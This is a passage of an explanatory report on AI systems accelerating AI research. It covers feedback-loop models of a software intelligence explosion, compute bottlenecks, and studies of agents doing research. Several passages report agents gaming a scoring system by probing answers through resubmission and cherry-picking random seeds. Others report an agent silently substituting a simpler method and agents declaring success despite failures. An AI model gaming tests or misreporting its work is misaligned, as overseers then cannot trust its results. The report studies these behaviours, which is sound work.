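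It's harder to say how much faster research was going as a result. Research also needs chips, so its pace should have risen less than the researchers' productivity, but METR's later investigation at Anthropic suggests it still rose a lot. If AI accounts for about 80% of a doubling in pace, as METR tentatively estimated, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. That would be hard to reach if researchers were only 1.5 times as productive, but possible if they were 2.5 times as productive and the need for chips didn't slow them too much.

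The gain to researchers may therefore be near the top of the range, or may have grown since March. AI could also be improving the models in ways that people wouldn't report in a survey about their own productivity, such as by writing training problems and grading the answers. Or METR's estimate may be too high. Anthropic could help show which explanation is right by asking managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, and by publishing how much compute each team had for that work.

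## When gains in AI research sustain their own acceleration

AI may have nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, but the pace could level off at that point. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the pace kept rising with the same staff and chips.

Two papers from 2026 give conditions under which gains in AI research would sustain their own acceleration. Both compare the help that better AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

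### The condition in three steps

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop. Higher algorithmic efficiency means a model of a given ability takes less compute to train, so a company can train more capable models on the chips it has. Those models do some of the company's research, and this added effort raises algorithmic efficiency again.

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, *C* for capability and *R* for research effort. In a standard economic model of innovation from 1995, leaving out constants,

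growth rate of *A* = *R*ᵃ / *A*ᵇ

The exponent *a* measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

If staff and chips stay the same, effort changes only because capability does, and capability changes only because efficiency does. Write *C* = *A*ᵏ and *R* = *C*ᵘ. The exponents *k* and *u* are elasticities: a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by about *k*%, and a 1% rise in capability raises effort by about *u*%. Putting the two together gives *R* = *A*ᵘᵏ, so

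growth rate of *A* = *A*ᵃᵘᵏ⁻ᵇ

Progress speeds up by itself if this exponent is positive, which means that *auk* must be greater than *b*. Dividing by *b* gives the condition:

(*a*/*b*) × *u* × *k* > 1

The first term, *a*/*b*, is the return to research. The second is the elasticity of effort with respect to capability, and the third is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency.

For example, let *a* and *b* both be 1 and *k* be 2. With no help from AI, *u* is zero, and each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. If *u* is 0.3, the product is 0.6, and each doubling still cuts the growth rate, but only by about a quarter. If *u* is 0.6, the product is 1.2, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%.

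A company can meet the condition for a while and then stop. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, and the gains would end. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect spurts because AI will probably help most with work whose results it can check easily, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new networks.

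### Putting numbers in

The return to research can be estimated from past growth rates. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, *R*ᵃ must have grown as fast as *A*ᵇ, so the return, *a*/*b*, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *C* is defined so that each additional index point multiplies it by *e* (about 2.718). This makes *u* roughly the proportional rise in research effort from one more point. Comparisons between models suggest that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, so the elasticity of *C* with respect to compute is about 6.5. If a gain in efficiency raises *C* as much as an equal gain in compute, *k* is also about 6.5.

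The condition is then 1 × *u* × 6.5 > 1, so *u* must exceed about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is about 9% a point, well below the threshold. To meet the threshold over the whole span, the uplift would have had to be *e* to the power 16/6.5, or roughly twelvefold. (Sixteen gains of exactly 15% would multiply to only about nine, because 0.15 here is a continuously compounded rate, equal to nearly 17% a point.)

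The table adds the range of 1.5 to 2.5 times, which seemed a more reasonable reading of the staff's estimate.

| Uplift over 16 points | Gain per point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| 2.5 times | 5.9% | 0.37 |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 0.56 |
| 11.7 times | 16.6% | 1.00 |

Neither the uplift nor the threshold is well measured. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the feedback weaker still. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, Anthropic would have been right at the threshold during that stretch. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The survey also covered Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the uplift doesn't quite correspond to the 16 points.

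The threshold depends heavily on the return to research. The estimate that efficiency triples each year dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a tenfold estimate that covers every stage of development. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, which the fourfold uplift would exceed. But effort may also have grown faster, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

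Under the paper's central estimates, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but assuming a different, defensible growth rate for efficiency makes it strong enough. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each infection causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a similar question about improvements in AI:

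reproduction number = share transmitted × gain / growing difficulty

The gain is how much a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity without bottlenecks. The share transmitted is how much of that gain reaches the next system after review, testing, training and deployment. The growing difficulty is how fast research becomes less productive as the easy improvements run out.

Suppose the gain is 3, the difficulty is 2 and half the gain gets through. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. An extra improvement in one generation leads to roughly three-quarters as much extra improvement in the next, then a little over half, and its effect dies away. Now suppose the company keeps the same AI and still has people review everything, but reorganizes the review to make it faster. Many of the AI's good ideas used to miss the next training run because review took so long, and now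 most of them get in. The share of the gain that gets through rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the reproduction number becomes 0.8 × 3 / 2 = 1.2. Each improvement now leads to a larger one in the next generation.

Growth can be slow even when the reproduction number is above one. If each development cycle takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.2, the effect of an extra improvement takes almost two years to double, however much research the company does in each cycle. With two-month cycles, it would take less than eight months. At first, a company with a reproduction number above one would look much like any other successful company.

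The reproduction number can also fall again. One of Burtsev's simulations starts with the values in this example and lets the transmitted share rise as AI improves. The number peaks at about 1.06, then drops below one as research gets harder, though the company keeps the progress it has made. A new kind of network design could open up more easy improvements and start another episode of self-sustaining acceleration.

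Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's work. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined number is 1.1. Even a careful study of one company could miss this.

Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the possibilities, because existing evidence isn't enough to estimate the gain, the transmitted share and the difficulty separately. The model therefore can't show which side of the threshold any company is on, but it does show that a company could cross it by removing a delay in its own organization.

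### Autonomy and acceleration are separate

Neither condition requires AI to work alone. Autonomy matters only through its effect on the numbers, which it could raise or lower. Burtsev points out that a highly autonomous system can transmit little of its gain if its work often fails evaluation, while a company full of people can transmit a lot if they review and adopt the AI's work efficiently. This leaves four possible combinations.

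| | With fixed staff and chips, progress doesn't keep accelerating | With fixed staff and chips, progress keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| **People direct or correct the work** | AI companies today, on the central calibration | A company with faster review and better models each round |
| **No person directs or corrects it** | An AI system that takes longer over each successor | Good's intelligence explosion |

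A company where people direct the work can benefit greatly from AI without self-sustaining acceleration. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number never reaches one, yet feedback still shortens the time to a distant capability milestone from 96 years to 74.

The acceleration could also sustain itself while people direct the work. Managers might choose every project and approve every model, but each model would help them enough to shorten the next cycle without new staff or chips. Amdahl's law implies that this can't go on forever if people's share of the work never shrinks. It could still last for several generations of models, which might be long enough to matter a great deal.

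AI systems might instead build their successors with no human involvement and still not cause an intelligence explosion, because each system could take longer than the last. For example, the first system might build a better one in three months, the second might take four months to build the third, and the third might take six months to build the fourth.

Full autonomy doesn't guarantee that acceleration will sustain itself, although I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the machine he imagined. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each gain in efficiency lets those chips run proportionally more AI researchers. Acceleration then sustains itself if and only if the return to research is above one.

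Published estimates of the return fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess and 1.2 from computer vision, among others. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and the AI researchers never duplicate each other's work. With a return of 0.83, the next three doublings take about 6.9, 8.0 and 9.2 months. With a return of 1.2, they take about 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. Physical limits would prevent that, but a great deal could happen before they were reached.

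Good might reply that an ultraintelligent machine could have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would ever have. This is a reasonable point, and such ideas could push the product above one even where the return to research is low. But how much they would speed up AI research has to be measured, so while an explosion might well follow from Good's machine, Good was too confident in saying that it "unquestionably" would.

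### The case for a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress that comes from better software, with no increase in hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that one is plausible once AI can do all AI R&D. A company could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would immediately become much faster. Whether it kept accelerating would depend on the return to research, which is how much software improves for a given increase in research effort.

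They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. Across several fields, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies a return above one. Most later estimates in Tadepalli's list are also above one, including one of 1.9 for language models, but most of their ranges extend below one.

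These estimates count researchers but not their compute, which grew over the same years and probably contributed to the progress. If it did, the return to researchers alone is lower than the estimates suggest, and adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less.

Tadepalli estimates the two kinds of progress that his model requires, without starting from full automation. He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, which means that doubling all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Self-sustaining acceleration requires slightly more than 2. His estimate for the range of tasks AI can do is 3.45, well above one. This second estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over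 about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

Both returns are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of draws. The ranges reflect patchy historical data, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so this figure is not the probability that such an acceleration will happen. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. Better data on how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run would do more to settle the question than better data on all the other inputs combined.

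Davidson and Houlden add in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the size of an explosion would depend on how far today's software is from its limits. A return above one could produce a brief burst of progress if those limits are close, or years of progress in a few months if they aren't.

The case gets stronger if hardware can improve too, because software then doesn't have to sustain the acceleration alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between research sectors, in which better software helps chip designers and better chips help software researchers. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite,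 within six years. Human bottlenecks don't change this as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The simulation assumes that AI can do all software research, so it can't show how soon that will happen.

### Whether experiments need more chips

Even if a shortage of chips limits how many large experiments a company can run, extra AI researchers could choose those experiments more carefully or learn from smaller ones. How much this helps depends on how well thinking can replace compute.

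Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of compute and researchers changed as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Like Demirer and colleagues, they estimated an elasticity of substitution, in this case between compute and researchers. If it is above one, more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below one, compute eventually limits research, and an explosion would require new ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

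The estimated elasticity was 2.58 when compute was measured as a raw quantity, so companies seemed able to substitute between labor and compute quite easily. It was about zero when compute was measured by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford, so companies seemed almost unable to substitute between them. Frontier models had grown so much that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute became cheaper.

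Neither estimate is strong, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and they combine reported figures with a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for that year, in which 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define research and training differently, but a constant third is clearly a weak assumption. The encouraging estimate also falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated a different way.

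Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments and training runs need, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. This works if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability. If they need experiments close to the frontier, those experiments will keep needing as much computation as before, because better algorithms also raise the frontier. If training the best model takes all of a company's chips for a month, a full-sized test of a new idea does too, however good the algorithms are.

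The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether small experiments predict large ones. If AI systems doing research became better than people at predicting what will work at full scale, they would relieve the bottleneck without new chips. But their predictions would have to keep improving to sustain the acceleration.

### Improvements that only work at scale

Chips could limit progress in another way if the gains from better algorithms depend on model size. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

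Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The most important innovation was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the size of 2023's models, most of this move produced a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied that by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the roughly 3,360-fold gain the team could reconstruct.

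This undermines the assumption that a gain in efficiency does as much as an equal gain in compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling efficiency to 200 on the same chips leaves capability at 10,000. In this case, an AI system could keep inventing better algorithms without any gain in capability until someone built more data centres.

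The evidence for this is suggestive and indirect. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate very far to reach the models of 2023. A small error in the estimate of how quickly the LSTM improves with size would change the result a lot. They also didn't test reinforcement learning or other recent methods, where AI may now be contributing most.

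Cunningham and colleagues plausibly reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their companies kept buying more chips, which gave them little reason to look for anything else. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems would search for ways to get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such improvements exist. A software intelligence explosion would therefore depend on improvements of a kind that has contributed only a small part of past gains.

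### Lambert's "lossy" loop

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI and expects it to speed up research for several years. But in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that friction will keep the self-improvement loop from taking off. For example, agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while top researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging the rest of the model. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

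Extra agents add less and less. A researcher may get a lot from three or four agents, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. And company leaders will still decide which projects get expensive compute.

These are good reasons to expect losses, but a loop with losses can still sustain an acceleration. In Burtsev's terms, friction lowers the share of the gain that gets through. If only half gets through but the gain is 5 and the difficulty is 2, the reproduction number is still 1.25. Lambert needs the stronger claim, which he does make, that losses grow as companies use more agents. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that gives this claim some support. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress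 roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. This was one run on one task, and better models might level off later.

The limit on how many tasks a person can think of would also matter much less if AI chose the tasks. Lambert expects AI systems to run into the same limit soon afterwards. That is possible, but it is a prediction about research judgement that researchers can't yet test well with current models.

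Lambert forecasts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Whether it does depends on the scale used to measure it. A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a fixed amount each time its compute is multiplied by ten, so a straight line on the index over time means exponential growth in compute and efficiency combined. Progress could therefore look linear on this index, as Lambert forecasts, and still be rapid.

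### Feedback or just more compute

Models have recently been improving faster on several measures. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task models can complete, doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. Tadepalli credits 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more compute. Not all of the software share came from AI speeding up AI research, because people were also finding better methods and AI companies were more than doubling their staff each year.

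Growth in training compute and efficiency is enough to explain the trend for most of this period, without any feedback. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises 6.5 points for each 2.718-fold increase in compute or efficiency, so compute growth adds about 10 points a year. Efficiency triples each year, which adds another 7. The total of 17 is close to the roughly 15.5 points a year that Anthropic's models gained before their recent acceleration.

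More compute is a poor explanation for Anthropic's new pace, as METR also concluded from its investigation there. Anthropic's lower estimate of that pace is 28.8 points a year. If efficiency still tripled each year, compute would have to grow about 28-fold a year to match it, but the world's stock of AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold. The higher estimate, 67.4 points, would require compute and efficiency together to grow more than 30,000-fold a year, so a single jump looks much more likely than a lasting trend.

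So something other than compute probably sped up, and AI's help with research is a good candidate. But even if AI caused the whole change, the pace might not keep rising. Burtsev writes that rapid progress is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of a self-amplifying loop, because plenty of money and talent can produce fast progress without one, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may still be slow.

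The clearest evidence would be a company whose AI progress kept accelerating after it stopped adding staff and chips. No leading company is likely to try this voluntarily, though a shortage of chips or electricity might force one to. Cunningham and colleagues suggest easier alternatives. Companies could publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running agents, which would allow a precise estimate of the return to research. They could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. If managers said twice the researchers would barely help without more compute, a software intelligence explosion would look much less likely.

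In a study METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the combined growth of compute and efficiency would become three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. A doubling of pace on the index at one company is already part of the way to that threefold increase, but growth in the companies' spending could produce some of the acceleration without any feedback.

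## Research that AI systems have carried out on their own

The strength of the feedback in AI research depends partly on how much research AI can do without help. By late 2026, agents had run several projects for days at a time with almost no assistance, and in some they got better results than people had. They did best when people had already chosen the problem and built a test to score the answers.

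### Speeding up training code

The simplest case is Anthropic's test with training code. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the code has to keep passing the same checks. In under a year, the speed-up Claude achieved rose from about 3 times to about 52 times.

Comparing the models with each other is more useful than comparing them with a skilled person, because each model faces the same task. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold gain, so that comparison covers a day's work at most, and Anthropic gives no figure for what a good engineer could do in a month. Gains are also much smaller when experts have already tuned the code, as with the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved.

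In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent spend about two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model whose code he had already worked on by hand. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by roughly 11%. Karpathy said that the gains were real but that the work was not yet groundbreaking research.

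### After the easy gains

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Early on, each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour, mostly because people were applying existing techniques. Since January 2025 it has cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. METR based these estimates on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's reading of the code, so they are very rough.

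In July 2026 METR reported how six models did as agents when they joined the contest at this late stage, starting from the record-holding code of March 2026, which took about 86 seconds to run. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the code again. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%.

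METR summarises results like these as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent does better on smaller budgets. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 to achieve a 1% gain, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The improvement of 1.5% is small and doesn't depend on these assumptions.

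The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer admired GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, which the agent devised after seeing in its logs where time was going, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Some changes worked only because they fitted this contest's exact finishing line.

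METR's test may understate what agents can do. The starting code already included some improvements found by AI, which left fewer for the agents to find. The agents also worked alone, and a person using an agent might do better than either would separately. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but doubts that a cheaper setup would have produced a much larger speed-up.

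### Apples within reach

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why agents might start quickly and then fall behind people. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is like a cheap robot that can pick only from the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

Let *λ* be the share of apples that the agent can reach. If *H* is spending on people, *A* is spending on agents, and *h* and *a* are the rates at which each finds apples, then

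share of apples left = *λ* × e^(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*hH*)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. The table shows the results if the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as a person with the same budget (a rate of 1 per $1,000 spent, compared with 0.1 for people).

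| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

In this example the expenditure horizon is just over $5,000. A company that spends another $5,000 on the same agent gains almost nothing, whereas a second $5,000 spent on people raises the share of apples they pick from 39% to 63%. The best split of $10,000 is about $1,800 for the agent and the rest for people, and together they pick 71% of the apples.

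An agent that can do a month's worth of a researcher's work can't necessarily do two months' worth by running twice as long. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied optimization problem by a week to a month of professional work before they needed a stronger model or a better scaffold. A new model would find improvements that the previous one couldn't, producing another burst of progress and then another plateau.

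METR's results roughly fit this pattern, although the newer AI systems kept finding small gains as they spent thousands of dollars. The model also leaves out the important possibility that a discovery by a person can create new easy improvements for agents to find. The number of easy improvements also depends on the kind of research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better at improving scaffolds, where an experiment is quick and cheap, than at pretraining, where it can take a long time to learn whether an idea works at scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI gets better at only some kinds of improvement, the others could hold back the whole feedback loop.

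### An open problem with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an AI safety problem with much more freedom. If AI becomes more capable than people, people will have to train models whose answers they can't reliably check. Researchers imitate this by having a weak model label examples, often wrongly, and training a stronger model on those labels. They want the stronger model to learn the task without learning the weak model's mistakes.

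In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured success by how much of the performance gap the strong model recovered. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a strong model that gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels has recovered three-quarters of the gap. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

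Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent proposed its own ideas, designed and ran experiments, and shared code and findings with the others. One method they invented, which recovered 75% on its own, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data.

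This was a striking result, but the researchers' 23% was a fairly easy score to beat. The researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents also had about seven times as many hours. A team of people with the same freedom and time might have done much better than 23%.

The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. An agent could change a single answer, resubmit, and learn from the new score which answer was correct. Other agents trained the model many times with different random settings and kept the version that happened to score highest. In a related task, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program to find out. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. According to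 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team caught and disqualified such entries.

People chose the problem, built the scoring system and watched for cheating, although Anthropic's June essay calls direction-setting "the only meaningful role a human played". They also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as looking inside the strong model or changing how much weight each example got. With these hints, the agents recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Without them, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much. More detailed instructions didn't help, and agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse.

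Wen and colleagues then tested whether the agents' methods worked on other datasets. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance on programming worse. They also tried another of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

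The production test is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail at scale, because it was a single attempt with one method and Wen and colleagues suspect they set it up badly. But a company trying to build a better model needs ideas that work at scale, and this project hasn't shown that the agents found any.

### Training a model from start to finish

Post-training turns a pretrained model, which can only continue text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. It is a large part of building a new model, and agents have become much better at it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well an agent can prepare a small pretrained model for a particular exam in ten hours on one chip. In March the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%.

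By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had raised the best agents' score to 39.0%. Measured from the untrained models' score of 7.5%, agents had closed about 72% of the gap with the developers, up from about 36% eight months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 36.2%.

Some of this improvement came from people who built better scaffolds. *TrainExplorer* uses GLM-5.2, which scored only 31.7% in Claude Code. The new scaffold gives the model a library of more than 300 papers and makes it change one part of the training process at a time, to isolate the effect of each change. Ordinary agents often start with a familiar training method and then make small adjustments to it. With the new scaffold, the agent switched to a different method in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% in Claude Code.

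Agents in this test have an advantage over the developers because they can train a separate model for each exam, while a developer usually needs one model that is good at everything. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set agents this harder task in the autumn. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, had to improve a small pretrained model from Alibaba's Qwen family at mathematics, logic, coding, general knowledge, following instructions and carrying out multi-step tasks. The agents could use public data but couldn't get answers from any stronger model. Their instructions were a single sentence asking for the highest score they could get.

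The agents raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3 in 104 hours. Alibaba's own instruction-following version of the model, from July 2025, scored 66.5. Because the agents might have tuned their model to the tests they could see, the researchers also used a second set that the agents didn't know existed. The agents' model scored 48.2 on these hidden tests, and Alibaba's scored 47.9. These differences are too small to show that either model is better overall, but matching the developer's model on hidden tests is stronger evidence of research ability than a high score on tests the agents could practise on.

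The averages combine very different results. On the visible tests, the agents' model was well ahead on tasks with many steps (95.6 to 81.8) and well behind on logic puzzles (63.0 to 79.5). Alibaba's version for difficult reasoning, trained from the same base, had much higher averages than either model, at 80.5 on the visible tests and 63.0 on the hidden ones. The agents also had indirect help, because much of the public data they used had been written by stronger models.

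The agents combined methods that people had already invented. They trained the model on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. Next they averaged the weights of each other's best models, and finally trained on the models' own shortest correct answers.

One agent found a flaw in how its model was trained, which is good diagnostic work of a kind that researchers do every week. The model kept repeating the same words when it always chose the most likely next word, as most of the tests required. Reinforcement learning hadn't fixed this because it used answers with words picked partly at random, and those rarely got stuck. The agent changed the training so that a quarter of the answers always used the most likely next word. Together with a better set of training problems, this raised the score from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other agents on its team adopted the idea.

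The agents were less careful about choosing what to study. Within an hour, all four had picked the same main source of training data. They later tried a few alternatives, but never compared two sources while holding everything else equal. They noticed when examples were too long or badly formatted, but they rarely checked whether the answers were correct.

The project cost about $11,800. Only 9% of that went to running the agents, and the rest went to chips for training and testing. Returns diminished steeply. The score on the visible tests passed 50 after about $1,100 of spending and 60 after about $2,400, while the last six points cost about $8,000. Human researchers would have seen diminishing returns too, so the slowdown alone doesn't show that the agents had reached the limit of their abilities.

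Here, Claude Opus 5.5 improved a much smaller and less capable model that people had already pretrained. It didn't build its own successor, and nobody then asked the improved model to train another. The researchers chose the tests, built the software for managing experiments, supplied some basic training code, and decided when to stop. Within those limits, the agents chose every experiment and needed no advice about how to do the research.

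### Research without a ready-made score

Most research has no score to improve, and agents do less well without one. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to get AI to produce four machine-learning papers, from finding an idea to writing up the results. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose and plan the research and Claude Code, with models from 2025, to carry it out. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on why one method of detecting attempts to misuse chatbots doesn't work, and a conference for papers with AI as first author accepted it.

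One failure came from a tendency that Trehan and Chopra call "implementation drift". The agent was supposed to combine two complicated methods for training a model to plan ahead. When training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, the agent switched to a simpler and more familiar method. Even if the code then ran successfully, it would no longer test the original idea. In other cases, agents lost track of earlier decisions or declared success despite obvious failures.

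People were also more involved than the word "autonomous" suggests. Trehan and Chopra chose the four ideas after seeking advice from researchers who had written related papers, and they usually decided when to abandon an experiment. They also edited the successful paper to tone down its claims. Their results are a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026, because the models they used were more than a year old by then.

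*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026), a larger study, suggests that agents now have less trouble running experiments than judging them. It examined eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 research tasks and found 12,712 failures, about 16 per attempt. Only 7.9% were engineering failures, such as crashes. The most common failure, present in 82.5% of attempts, was "uncorrected self-awareness", where an agent recognised a problem with its work but didn't correct it.

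These counts don't show how serious each failure was, and one crash can ruin a project that would have survived several exaggerated claims. But they are consistent with *Athanor*, where only 26 of 500 jobs failed and the agents' main weaknesses were in checking data and considering alternatives. An agent that notices a flaw and continues anyway can produce something that looks finished, so a person has to read it carefully to find the flaw.

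### Choosing the next step

Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into two problems: telling whether an idea has worked, which better tests can help with, and deciding what deserves to be tested. The projects with a ready-made score provide little evidence about the second problem, because people had already decided what was worth testing before the agents started.

Anthropic has tested a small part of this ability using real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model had done badly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the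 better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

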